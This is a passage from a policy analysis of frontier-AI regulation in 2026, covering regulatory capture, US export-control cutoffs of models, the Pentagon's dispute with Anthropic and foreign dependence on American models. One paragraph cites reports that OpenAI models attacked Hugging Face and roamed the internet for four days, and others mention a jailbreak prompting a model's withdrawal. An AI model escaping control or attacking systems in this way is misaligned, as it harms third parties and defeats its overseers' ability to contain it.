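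Most of the experts feared that companies would secure weak regulation or avoid it altogether. Only three talked about companies using policy to affect competition, and two were sceptical. One said AI developers were not yet trying to protect their markets through regulation because they had not successfully commercialised their products. The other said regulatory barriers to entry did not matter when a training run cost a billion dollars.

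| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it as important (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by presenting regulation as a gift to China | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding or otherwise influencing academics | 10 |
| Managing information, for example by withholding facts about a model | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
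| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues say capture requires both industry influence and a result that harms the public interest, so a rule that does no such harm is not capture, even if a company lobbied for it. They also doubt the sincerity of some people who complain of capture, including Andreessen. His firm invests in technology companies and had promised money to political candidates who oppose what it considers misguided regulation.

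The seventeen interviews are better evidence of how influence works than of how common it is, and the findings are nearly three years old. One of the sceptics' reasons no longer applies, because the leading developers now have a large market to protect. Menlo Ventures estimates that customers paid more than $37 billion for access to AI models in 2025. The sceptics' other reason has become stronger as training costs have risen.

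More recent evidence also shows companies mostly resisting regulation. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues examined 100 news articles and found 249 instances of tactics that companies use to influence or escape regulation. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. News articles are not a representative sample of lobbying, and the researchers do not claim to measure how much capture occurs. But their examples include a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. Its backers include Andreessen's firm, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI once asked for licensing, but its president now helps fund a campaign for lighter rules.

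### Keeping competitors out without a regulator

A company that hosts a frontier model has some power to keep out rivals without the state's help, which Stigler assumed an industry needs. Many other businesses depend on the company's permission to use its model. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, report that nine in ten companies in a 2025 group at the startup programme Y Combinator were building their business around AI. Nearly all of them relied on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which also sell their own applications.

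In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, whose programming tool used Claude, after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. A business may have good reasons not to supply its main rival, but Anthropic was not acting to prevent misuse. Anthropic also sells its own programming tool, Claude Code, so the decision cut a competitor's access to a model it needed to compete.

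The distillation safeguard in Fable 5 is a harder case, because Anthropic had both a security reason and a commercial reason for it. A model trained on Fable's answers may lack Fable's safeguards, and it may also take customers from Anthropic. For two days, Anthropic hid the fact that it was switching some users to a weaker model. Those users could not contest a decision they did not know about, and researchers could have mistaken the weaker model's answers for Fable's best work. Once Anthropic made the switch visible, users could complain or use another model, but the restriction remained.

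The security reason supports a narrow limit, such as one on copying Fable's ability to write exploits. It is a much weaker reason to stop someone from using Fable to develop a harmless language model. Anthropic would have a stronger case for a broad limit if it could show that developers cannot copy the harmless abilities without also copying the dangerous ones.

Ramzanali and Wheeler want laws that forbid model providers from discriminating unfairly in price, speed or quality, or from cutting off customers because they compete with the provider in another market. American law once imposed similar duties on railways and telephone companies. Such laws could still allow safety restrictions. If Anthropic stops customers without special approval from using its models to write exploits, and applies the same limit to its own products, the restriction is at least consistent with a concern about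 misuse. If Anthropic keeps an ability in its own product but denies it to a similar competitor, the company should have to explain why.

### Useful rules and exemptions for small companies

A company can benefit from a rule that the public also needs. Drug regulation became much stricter after thalidomide, a drug sold without adequate testing, caused birth defects and deaths in the 1960s. Large drug companies may find the testing rules easier to meet than small ones do, but few people would abolish the rules for that reason. If frontier models can help people make biological weapons, releasing them is just as dangerous whether or not Anthropic profits from a rule against it.

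Legislators can also write rules that exempt small companies. Two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, apply to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more, according to Frazier's *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026). Amodei cites both as examples of how to protect smaller developers. The table applies the same threshold to the hypothetical $20 million cost, which is not an estimate of what either law costs.

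| Annual revenue | Bill as a share of revenue, no exemption | With an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | 0% |
| $499 million | 4% | 0% |
| $500 million | 4% | 4% |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The exemption removes the burden from the smallest company. The disadvantage now falls on a middle-sized challenger, which pays 20 times as large a share of its revenue as the $10 billion company. Frazier notes that startups dispute the claim that revenue thresholds spare them compliance costs. They could still bear some of these costs if, for example, large customers demanded the same safety documents from every supplier.

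Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product yet could train a frontier model and stay below the threshold. Exempting it from a disclosure law may be acceptable to protect startups, but exempting it from a licence meant to stop the release of models that help make weapons would defeat the licence's purpose. Such a licence would have to depend on what a model can do, as Altman proposed in 2023, and small companies would need other help with the cost, such as free testing by a public body.

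### Telling capture from sincere concern

If a company adopts a costly safety measure before any law requires it, that is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to bear the same costs. Anthropic's voluntary commitments are consistent with either sincerity or this motive.

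A better test would be whether the company supports rules that bring it no competitive advantage. A developer that wants licensing for safety should accept public funding for smaller companies' tests, legal liability for its own models, and an independent regulator that can block them. A company that supports licensing but fights these additions deserves more suspicion. Amodei has accepted one of them, since his June proposal would let the government block models that fail outside tests, including Anthropic's. Wei and colleagues note that many companies are much less supportive of AI regulation in private than in public, so lobbying records would also help.

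Whether the danger is real needs separate evidence. A company's motives for raising the alarm matter a great deal when it is the only source for the claim, as often happens with unreleased models, but much less if independent testers confirm, for example, that a model can help a novice carry out a biological attack.

Once a licensing rule is in force, researchers could study its effects as Stigler studied those of trucking and banking rules. They could compare how long new and established companies wait for approval, and check whether the regulator rejects newcomers whose models did as well in tests as those it approved. A fall in the number of new developers would not prove that the rule was keeping them out, because rising training costs could also explain it. For a rule with a $500 million revenue threshold, they could check whether companies stop growing just below it or sell themselves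 to larger rivals before they reach it.

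## What happens when a government controls release?

In 2026 the US government gained much of a licensing agency's power without a licensing law. Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning that developers need official approval in practice although no law requires it. A licensing law would specify which agency decides, what developers must prove about a model, and where they can appeal. Without one, the government relies on requests, which are hard to challenge in court.

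### How a request becomes a requirement

Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary framework in June, could not have made testing compulsory on its own, so the pressure to take part had to come from somewhere else. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order invokes no statute that would support a requirement, and predicts that courts would quickly have blocked one.

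*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's version of the dispute over Fable 5, as told by former White House adviser David Sacks. Officials first asked Anthropic to fix a jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. The Commerce Department then used export controls to force a withdrawal. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed.

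A threat can work even if officials would probably not carry it out. Suppose a two-week delay would cost a developer $50 million and a forced shutdown $1 billion. The developer expects to lose less by accepting the delay if it thinks refusing carries more than a 5% chance of a shutdown. The threat can also be unstated. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every future frontier model.

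Companies may also comply for their own reasons. OpenAI said it thought cooperation was the quickest way to a broad launch. Just Security suggests that leading developers benefit from official approval because it makes them look responsible and helps them keep out competitors. Two cases, a refusal that was followed by a sanction and a request that OpenAI complied with, are not enough to prove why OpenAI complied. The best evidence against de facto licensing would be a developer refusing a request without being penalized.

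### What export-control law allows

The Export Administration Regulations govern what American companies may send abroad, including software and technical knowledge. They also cover some transfers inside the country. If a company in California gives controlled source code to an engineer from India, the law can treat this as an export to India, known as a "deemed export". This rule does not apply if the engineer is a US citizen or permanent resident.

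Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might try to control under these rules.

| Target | Whom a control would reach | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Mostly the developer's own foreign employees, since a hosted model's weights stay on its servers | Few doubts that weights are technology, but the government rescinded its rule listing them in 2025 |
| Dangerous answers, such as working exploits | Foreign users who receive them | Officials would have to show which answers help people develop or use controlled items |
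| Any use of the hosted model | All foreign users, including customers' foreign staff | Using software on someone else's server has not traditionally counted as an export |

The June directive took the broadest option, which has the weakest legal support. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the technology. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Its rules also exclude object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it.

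The government's best reply is that access allows distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories do this to its models, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. A piece in the Harvard Law Review argues that the rule on object code defeats this argument. The comparison with object code would be less convincing if distillation recovered far more of a model than reverse engineering recovers of a program.

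The directive also covered more people than its stated reasons did. The rule on military intelligence applies only to a defined set of countries, yet the directive covered Canadian lawyers and British nurses as well as Chinese officers. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the case for such breadth, which is that if a jailbreak might give foreigners cyber capabilities, the cautious course is to stop everything first and settle the technical merits later. That argument supports a short suspension, but it weakens with each day that officials could have narrowed the order.

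A ban on foreign access is also hard for customers to follow. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that an American company might have to stop its foreign employees from using the model indirectly through internal tools or automated agents. And a control on weights could exclude some of the researchers a developer needs to fix the flaw that worries officials.

### Authority from Congress

Under the major questions doctrine, American courts expect an agency to show clear authority from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic and political importance. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that a system of government approval for AI models would therefore need a new statute.

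A single export order is easier to defend because Congress has already authorised export controls, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 attaches conditions. The President must lead a regular interagency process to identify emerging technologies essential to national security (GovInfo), and the process must include a period for public comment (FindLaw). The Commerce Secretary may then control the technologies "identified" in this way, and may start with interim controls by informing a company directly.

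On a plain reading, even the interim controls apply only to technology that the process has identified. The head of the export-control bureau says the June directive did not need interagency review. He may be right, particularly since the directive also relied on the separate rule about military intelligence, but no court has decided the question.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) mentions another route, the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. To use it, the government would at least have to say openly that it was compelling a company.

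### Reasons, hearings and appeals

Most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires public comment on new rules and lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions. Congress exempted export controls from both provisions. A company can still argue that an official went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, but it has a much harder time arguing that the decision was unreasonable.

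In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, called an earlier version of the exemption unnecessary and recommended that Congress repeal it. The Conference accepted that foreign policy and national security are sensitive and wanted judicial review that would burden them as little as possible.

The one known lawsuit against the Fable directive ended without a ruling. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court on June 23 to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion dropped the case once foreign access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm. Similarly, in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), an earlier dispute over export rules for 3-D-printed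 gun files, the government asked a Texas court to dismiss the claims because the State Department no longer regulated those files.

An official can impose a restriction, get what he wants and lift it before a judge decides whether it was lawful. Courts may hear a dispute that is already over if it is likely to recur and would always end before they could rule, but someone must be willing to keep paying for the case.

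Due process also gives developers some protection. The Constitution bars the government from taking someone's liberty or property without fair procedure, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. Mark and Scher think due process claims pose little danger to a well-drafted approval law, but they advise Congress to say exactly when a developer becomes entitled to release a model. A developer probably has a stronger claim when officials withdraw a product already on sale, as with Fable, than when they delay a first release.

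### Are model weights speech?

The government tried to license software exports in the 1990s too. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining it. The law classed such software as a munition, so he needed a licence. Bernstein argued that this was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, and a district court agreed in 1996.

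In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court also sided with Bernstein, but its reasoning covered only source code, which programmers use to explain ideas to one another, and not object code, which instructs a machine. The court then agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before a final decision, so *Bernstein* never became binding precedent. Other judges were divided. In *Karn* (1996), a court let the government restrict the export of a disk of encryption code, even though anyone could export the book that printed the same code. In *Junger* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

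Snuffle is a poor comparison for a frontier model's weights because a person wrote it for other people to read, while the weights are billions of numbers that come out of a training process and that nobody reads as an argument. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. The comparison with a hosted model is even weaker, because Bernstein wanted to publish his own work and Anthropic was selling a service whose workings it keeps secret.

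Users may have a stronger free-speech claim than developers. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people create with a language model, as they protect what people write with other tools. A rule that cuts off access to the model would then affect the speech of everyone who writes with it.

Even if the First Amendment applies, a government may require advance permission under some conditions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, to go to court themselves and to prove their case there. Mark and Scher think an AI approval system could pass a similar test if Congress built in these safeguards. The secret August framework has no visible equivalent of them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), Vagle considers the First Amendment status of weights unclear but would build First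 Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway.

### Atomic secrets as a precedent

Supporters of stricter control can cite a better-known precedent, the Atomic Energy Act. It makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. Mark and Scher suggest a similar system for dangerous AI research. They note that physicists began the secrecy themselves. From 1940, Leo Szilard and others withheld papers, including one showing that graphite could help run a nuclear reactor. After making faulty measurements, German scientists rejected graphite and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it.

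The precedent shows that secrecy can delay a dangerous programme, and that Congress can pass a statute giving officials strong powers over information. But much of the delay came from the difficulty of producing the materials. Mark and Scher note that scientists had already published the basic physics, but a bomb still required enormous industrial facilities. Someone who steals a model's weights, by contrast, can run the model on computers that many businesses already own.

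Secrecy about bombs also did ordinary people little harm, because they had no use for a warhead design. But when officials withhold a general-purpose model, a hospital or a small software company loses a tool it could use. Atomic secrecy is therefore a better precedent for protecting narrow secrets, such as a method for getting a model to design a pathogen, than for withholding a whole model.

This precedent is also harder to use in court than it looks. Mark and Scher expect judges to treat a ban on publishing research as the most suspect kind of prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. In 1979 a judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case six months later, after similar material appeared elsewhere.

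### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Claude. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept them. Anthropic refused on February 26, and on March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply chain risk. These dates come from the later court opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

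The "supply chain risk" label normally applies to companies with ties to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Besides ending a contract, the label lets the department forbid its contractors to use Anthropic's products in their work for the department. Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

Anthropic won the first case on August 27, when Judge Rita Lin in California rejected the designation made under a law about the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage military systems. She also found that Hegseth had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and issued a permanent injunction.

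Anthropic lost the second case on September 25, when the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the 2018 law behind it covers risks from "any person", not only an adversary. The majority held that the department did not have to show hostile intent. It also excused the department's failure to give the required notice, calling the error harmless.

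Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied partly on Claude having declined to answer questions from one agency's researchers and on Anthropic having objected that a potential operation would break its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that by then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority attributed the designation to the failed contract talks and found no connection with Anthropic's speech. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about motive from the same record.

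On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, with the petition still pending, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. For now, the injunction blocks one designation, and the other remains in force.

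The Pentagon has good reasons to buy a different model, but they do less to justify a label that puts pressure on Anthropic's other customers. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, says that many of its suppliers make weapons and can't depend on a tool whose terms forbid weapons development. It is also strange for a company's executives to decide which lawful military operations may go ahead. The case for the label is weaker still because the military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

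The ruling could also affect disputes over release. If a supplier can be labeled a security risk merely because it can change or limit its product, officials can use that label to threaten almost any company that hosts a model.

### Favouritism and retaliation

Critics who disagree about most regulation see similar dangers in government control of release. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) dislikes the idea of an agency that approves AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, but thinks the present arrangement may be worse, because a drug company at least gets technical standards, published reasons and a chance to appeal. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June order as the start of an involuntary approval system. The left-leaning Center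 for American Progress agrees, but would let a president restrict a model temporarily under rules set by Congress.

Officials could favour one developer by delaying the release of a competitor's model. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving one from a rival company in which his family has invested. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that some developers have made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions. Neither source shows that a donation led to an approval.

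There is more evidence for retaliation, though it is mixed. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order against Anthropic and linked it to the Pentagon's earlier break with the company. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. But officials did act on a real jailbreak report, and they soon asked OpenAI to hold back its model too. OpenAI got a request and a two-week preview, whereas Anthropic got an order that took effect within hours. However, the government says Anthropic had already refused a request.

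A government that controls release could also influence what a model says. Trump has issued an executive order against "woke AI", and the Center for American Progress fears that officials might secretly demand changes to a model's answers before approving it. The Supreme Court ruled in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. The ruling protects a developer only if someone can prove the threat, and a developer waiting for approval has a strong reason not to report it.

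Political rivals might get unequal access. The Center for American Progress points out that, under the unpublished rules, the administration could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. No such case is known. The effect would depend on the restriction. Early access to all of GPT-5.6 might help a campaign analyse voters or write advertisements, while Mythos 5.2 offers little that Fable lacks, except in cybersecurity and biology. But outsiders would have trouble noticing favouritism in either case. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with approved access in August and found no published criteria for choosing them.

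### Discretion or a temporary power?

Supporters of government control can reasonably ask why a company should decide whether a dangerous model goes on sale. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. An OpenAI executive quoted by Just Security said that no laboratory should make the decision alone. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that companies' commercial interests may differ from the public interest.

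This argument supports public authority over release much more than secret authority, because voters can't judge a decision they never hear about. The White House weakened its claim to accountability when an official denied that the government had approved GPT-5.6. If the release had gone badly, the administration and OpenAI could each have said that the other had made the decision.

Secrecy is easier to justify when it protects evidence. A published test of a model's cyberattack skills might show attackers which flaws to look for, and developers could train their models to pass it. De Mooy accepts this and points to older export rules, under which the government published thresholds such as encryption key length but kept its assessment methods secret. A similar rule for AI could name the dangerous capabilities and keep the test questions classified. Publishing the number, length and outcomes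 of reviews would rarely help an attacker.

Officials also need some discretion in judging technical evidence. Congress can't decide in advance how serious a jailbreak is, and Mark and Scher worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for such a fast-changing technology. An expert agency could make that judgement within limits set by law. But the need for technical judgement doesn't justify letting officials choose which companies face a test, or which customers receive the model, without stating their criteria.

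Speed is the strongest reason for acting without a hearing. In August, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) cited the OpenAI models that had attacked Hugging Face and roamed the internet for four days. A month of public comment would be too slow during such an incident. But Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, observes that the government has few options between inaction and a shutdown. The government could have asked a court or an independent panel for permission to block one capability in Fable and leave the rest of the model available.

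An emergency justifies only a temporary power to restrict access. If officials could have acted alone for up to 14 days, that would have covered the whole GPT-5.6 preview. Fable was unavailable for 19 days, so they would have needed someone else's agreement for the last five. De Mooy wants release to be the default when the time runs out, unless the government names its legal authority and gives its reasons. This would be risky if testers were close to confirming a serious danger, so a judge would need to be able to extend the restriction at short notice.

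A time limit alone would also not solve the problem that ended Legion's lawsuit, because officials could impose one short restriction after another and lift each before a court ruled. They would have less reason to do so if every emergency order led to a written decision on whether it was lawful, even if the model was already back on sale.

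## What does restriction mean for other countries?

Elections, courts and public-records laws can restrain American officials, but they mostly serve people inside the United States. When those officials or an American developer restrict a frontier model, foreign users are affected without having had a say in the decision, and few have a comparable supplier at home. A government that can cut off another country's access can also demand concessions for maintaining it.

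### Depending on a foreign model

The EU estimates that it relies on outside providers for more than 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. A business can often keep using a program installed on its own computers after a political dispute, but a hosted model stops working when its developer stops serving it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes from the June directive that even allies can lose access to a frontier model overnight.

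Existing legal protections do little about this. Microsoft has promised Europeans that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its services, but a lawsuit can easily outlast the 19 days for which Fable 5 was unavailable. The EU's AI Act lets officials demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but does not oblige a developer to keep offering the model in Europe.

Foreign customers may get less access to frontier AI even without a political dispute. In a May essay excerpted in Climateer Invest's *Cut Off* (2026), the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that developers have to ration computing power because it is scarce and each request to a model uses some that somebody else could have used. Ordinary software, by contrast, costs little to supply to one more customer.

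How much a cutoff harms a country depends on how good its alternatives are. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) uses the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best systems and cheap or open-source substitutes. As an invented example, suppose a country gains €10 billion a year from an American model and would still gain €8 billion from a substitute. A six-month cutoff would cost it €1 billion, so a 5% yearly chance of one costs €50 million a year on average. Few governments would spend billions on a model of their own to avoid that. But if the substitute were worth only €2 billion a year and the cutoff lasted five years, the same 5% chance would cost €2 billion a year on average. These figures leave out whatever the supplier could extract just by threatening a cutoff.

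### Japan's request for Mythos

In May 2026, officials from Japan's three largest banks asked the visiting US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, for access to Mythos, a private company's AI model, which they hoped to use to find weaknesses in their systems. Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* reported that the Japanese government made the same request on their behalf. Bessent said access would come within two weeks. On May 22, while the banks waited, Japan's financial regulator urged institutions to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, if necessary by suspending their own systems, according to Kyodo News' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI*.

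Anthropic gave the Japanese government and several financial institutions access to its model when it expanded access on June 2. The finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said it was "unacceptable" for Japanese institutions to fall behind other countries in this field, according to Kyodo News' *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*. By then the American launch partners had already had eight weeks to search their own code for flaws. Their repairs to shared software also helped Japanese banks, but didn't fix programs the banks had written themselves. Most countries were worse off than Japan, because the expansion reached organisations in only about 15 countries.

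Ten days later the directive cut foreigners off from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It did not name the older Mythos Preview, so it is unclear how much access Japanese users lost. When officials eased the order on June 26, they let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 while foreign partners were still waiting, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Japanese banks had also obtained GPT-5.5-Cyber from OpenAI. Having a second supplier protects them against one company's decisions, but the US government could restrict both suppliers.

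Unequal access can also help a country attack others. Leicht suggests that an intelligence agency with a private stock of software flaws would want to know which of them a new model will reveal, so it can use them before anyone fixes them. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reports that Chinese officials fear the United States could use Mythos against Chinese systems. Neither source offers evidence that such attacks have happened.

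### Build or bargain

The European Commission said in response to the June cutoff that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". A week earlier it had presented plans for technological sovereignty, including a law to expand the infrastructure for advanced AI. European researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* agreed that the cutoff was a warning but disagreed about how to respond.

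Some want Europe to build its own models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", referring to the aircraft maker that European countries created together. In Britain, a group that includes BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced what it calls the country's first fully sovereign frontier model. The French developer Mistral was negotiating to raise €3 billion, according to 24 Chasa's *Политико: Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, a Bulgarian summary of a Politico article. That might pay for one frontier model, if training costs run into the billions. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen thinks Mistral has fallen far behind, and says Europe also lacks the large data centres and electricity needed.

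Others would rather secure access to American models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute recommends contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. Austrian state secretary Alexander Pröll asked the Commission to look into bringing Anthropic's headquarters to the EU. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* calls this idea unrealistic. Many European companies still choose American technology because it works better. In May, Thales itself signed a partnership with Google for a "sovereign" cloud in Germany.

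Governments have also tried diplomacy. On September 21, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, joined the Commission in signing the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They want mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents and possibly an international institution that can verify compliance. They also want stronger oversight without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, but they do not say who would supply the models. In November, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) committed six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Three days later, Britain and Norway agreed to explore cooperation on computing, defence and model testing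 in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. The US government signed none of these documents, so they would not stop it from ordering another cutoff.

Winter-Levy thinks countries should look for a place in the AI supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to exclude them. The Netherlands has one because ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A newsletter from Forethought proposes that allies help the United States compete with China in return for continued access, but concedes that it is hard to make sure they get it. Both strategies favour countries that already have something the United States needs. Kenya and Moldova, which signed the September call, would have much less to offer, even if their hospitals and power grids badly needed protection.

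### China's controls on its own models

China has supplied many of the cheap models that other countries use instead of American ones, but it may now restrict them too. In the summer of 2026 its Ministry of Commerce talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access. On October 16 the government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned or restricted exports.

Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights and core technology of a model that crosses any of three thresholds, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

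- training that used at least 10²⁶ computing operations, about five times as many as the largest Chinese models had used by October;
- at least two trillion parameters, which four Chinese models had reached, among them Kimi K3;
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or use.

The third threshold could cover many models, because ranking bodies disagree and a top-ten place on one narrow measure might be enough to meet it. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the rule more narrowly, as applying to models trained on "important data". Chinese regulators define this as data whose leak could endanger security, the economy or public safety.

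The draft also contains outright bans on AI that writes malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure and on models offered as a service after training on China's most sensitive "core data", according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

Foreign users would keep much of their current access. China's proposed export controls don't cover weights that are already public, and the government has promised streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. Access to certain AI services through websites and APIs would also stay unrestricted, according to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. It is less certain whether foreign companies could download the weights of future models. Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion parameters, well above the threshold in the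 proposed controls.

The comment period ended on November 15, and on December 3 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the licensing rules as a proposal. One part, which requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, has been in force since October 16. ChinaTalk thinks the government is collecting data before it decides what to license.

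The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. A column in Business Standard notes that governments have often used security as a cover for protecting their industries, but it sees real concern behind China's shift because cheap models had been extending the country's economic power. Yet when the United States tightened export controls on chips and model weights in January 2025, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused it of creating hierarchies in AI and depriving developing countries of progress, according to Shine's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions*. Countries that turned to Chinese models to avoid depending on the United States may soon need a licence from the Chinese government.

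### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In his June essay, Amodei proposed that democracies form a coalition to build AI according to their common values. Members would freely share chips and chip-making equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, use AI to defend one another and spread AI's economic benefits, partly by helping developing countries. In return, each member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. Amodei wants joining to become steadily more attractive and staying outside less so. Countries that are "less naturally aligned" could join once they met the standards, and ideally every country would join.

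His case depends on a forecast that AI will soon be the main source of military and economic power. If he is right, selling chips to a repressive government could help it oppress its own people and threaten its neighbours. Conditional membership would also give some governments a reason to reform.

The proposal is less clear about countries that are neither democracies nor adversaries. Amodei proposes in one place to deny chips to adversaries, and in another to deny the supply chain to everyone outside the coalition. Members would get chips, but he does not explicitly give them the right to use one another's frontier models. The June directive cut off allies as well as rivals, so a democracy inside the coalition could still lose access unless the United States accepted some limit on its own power.

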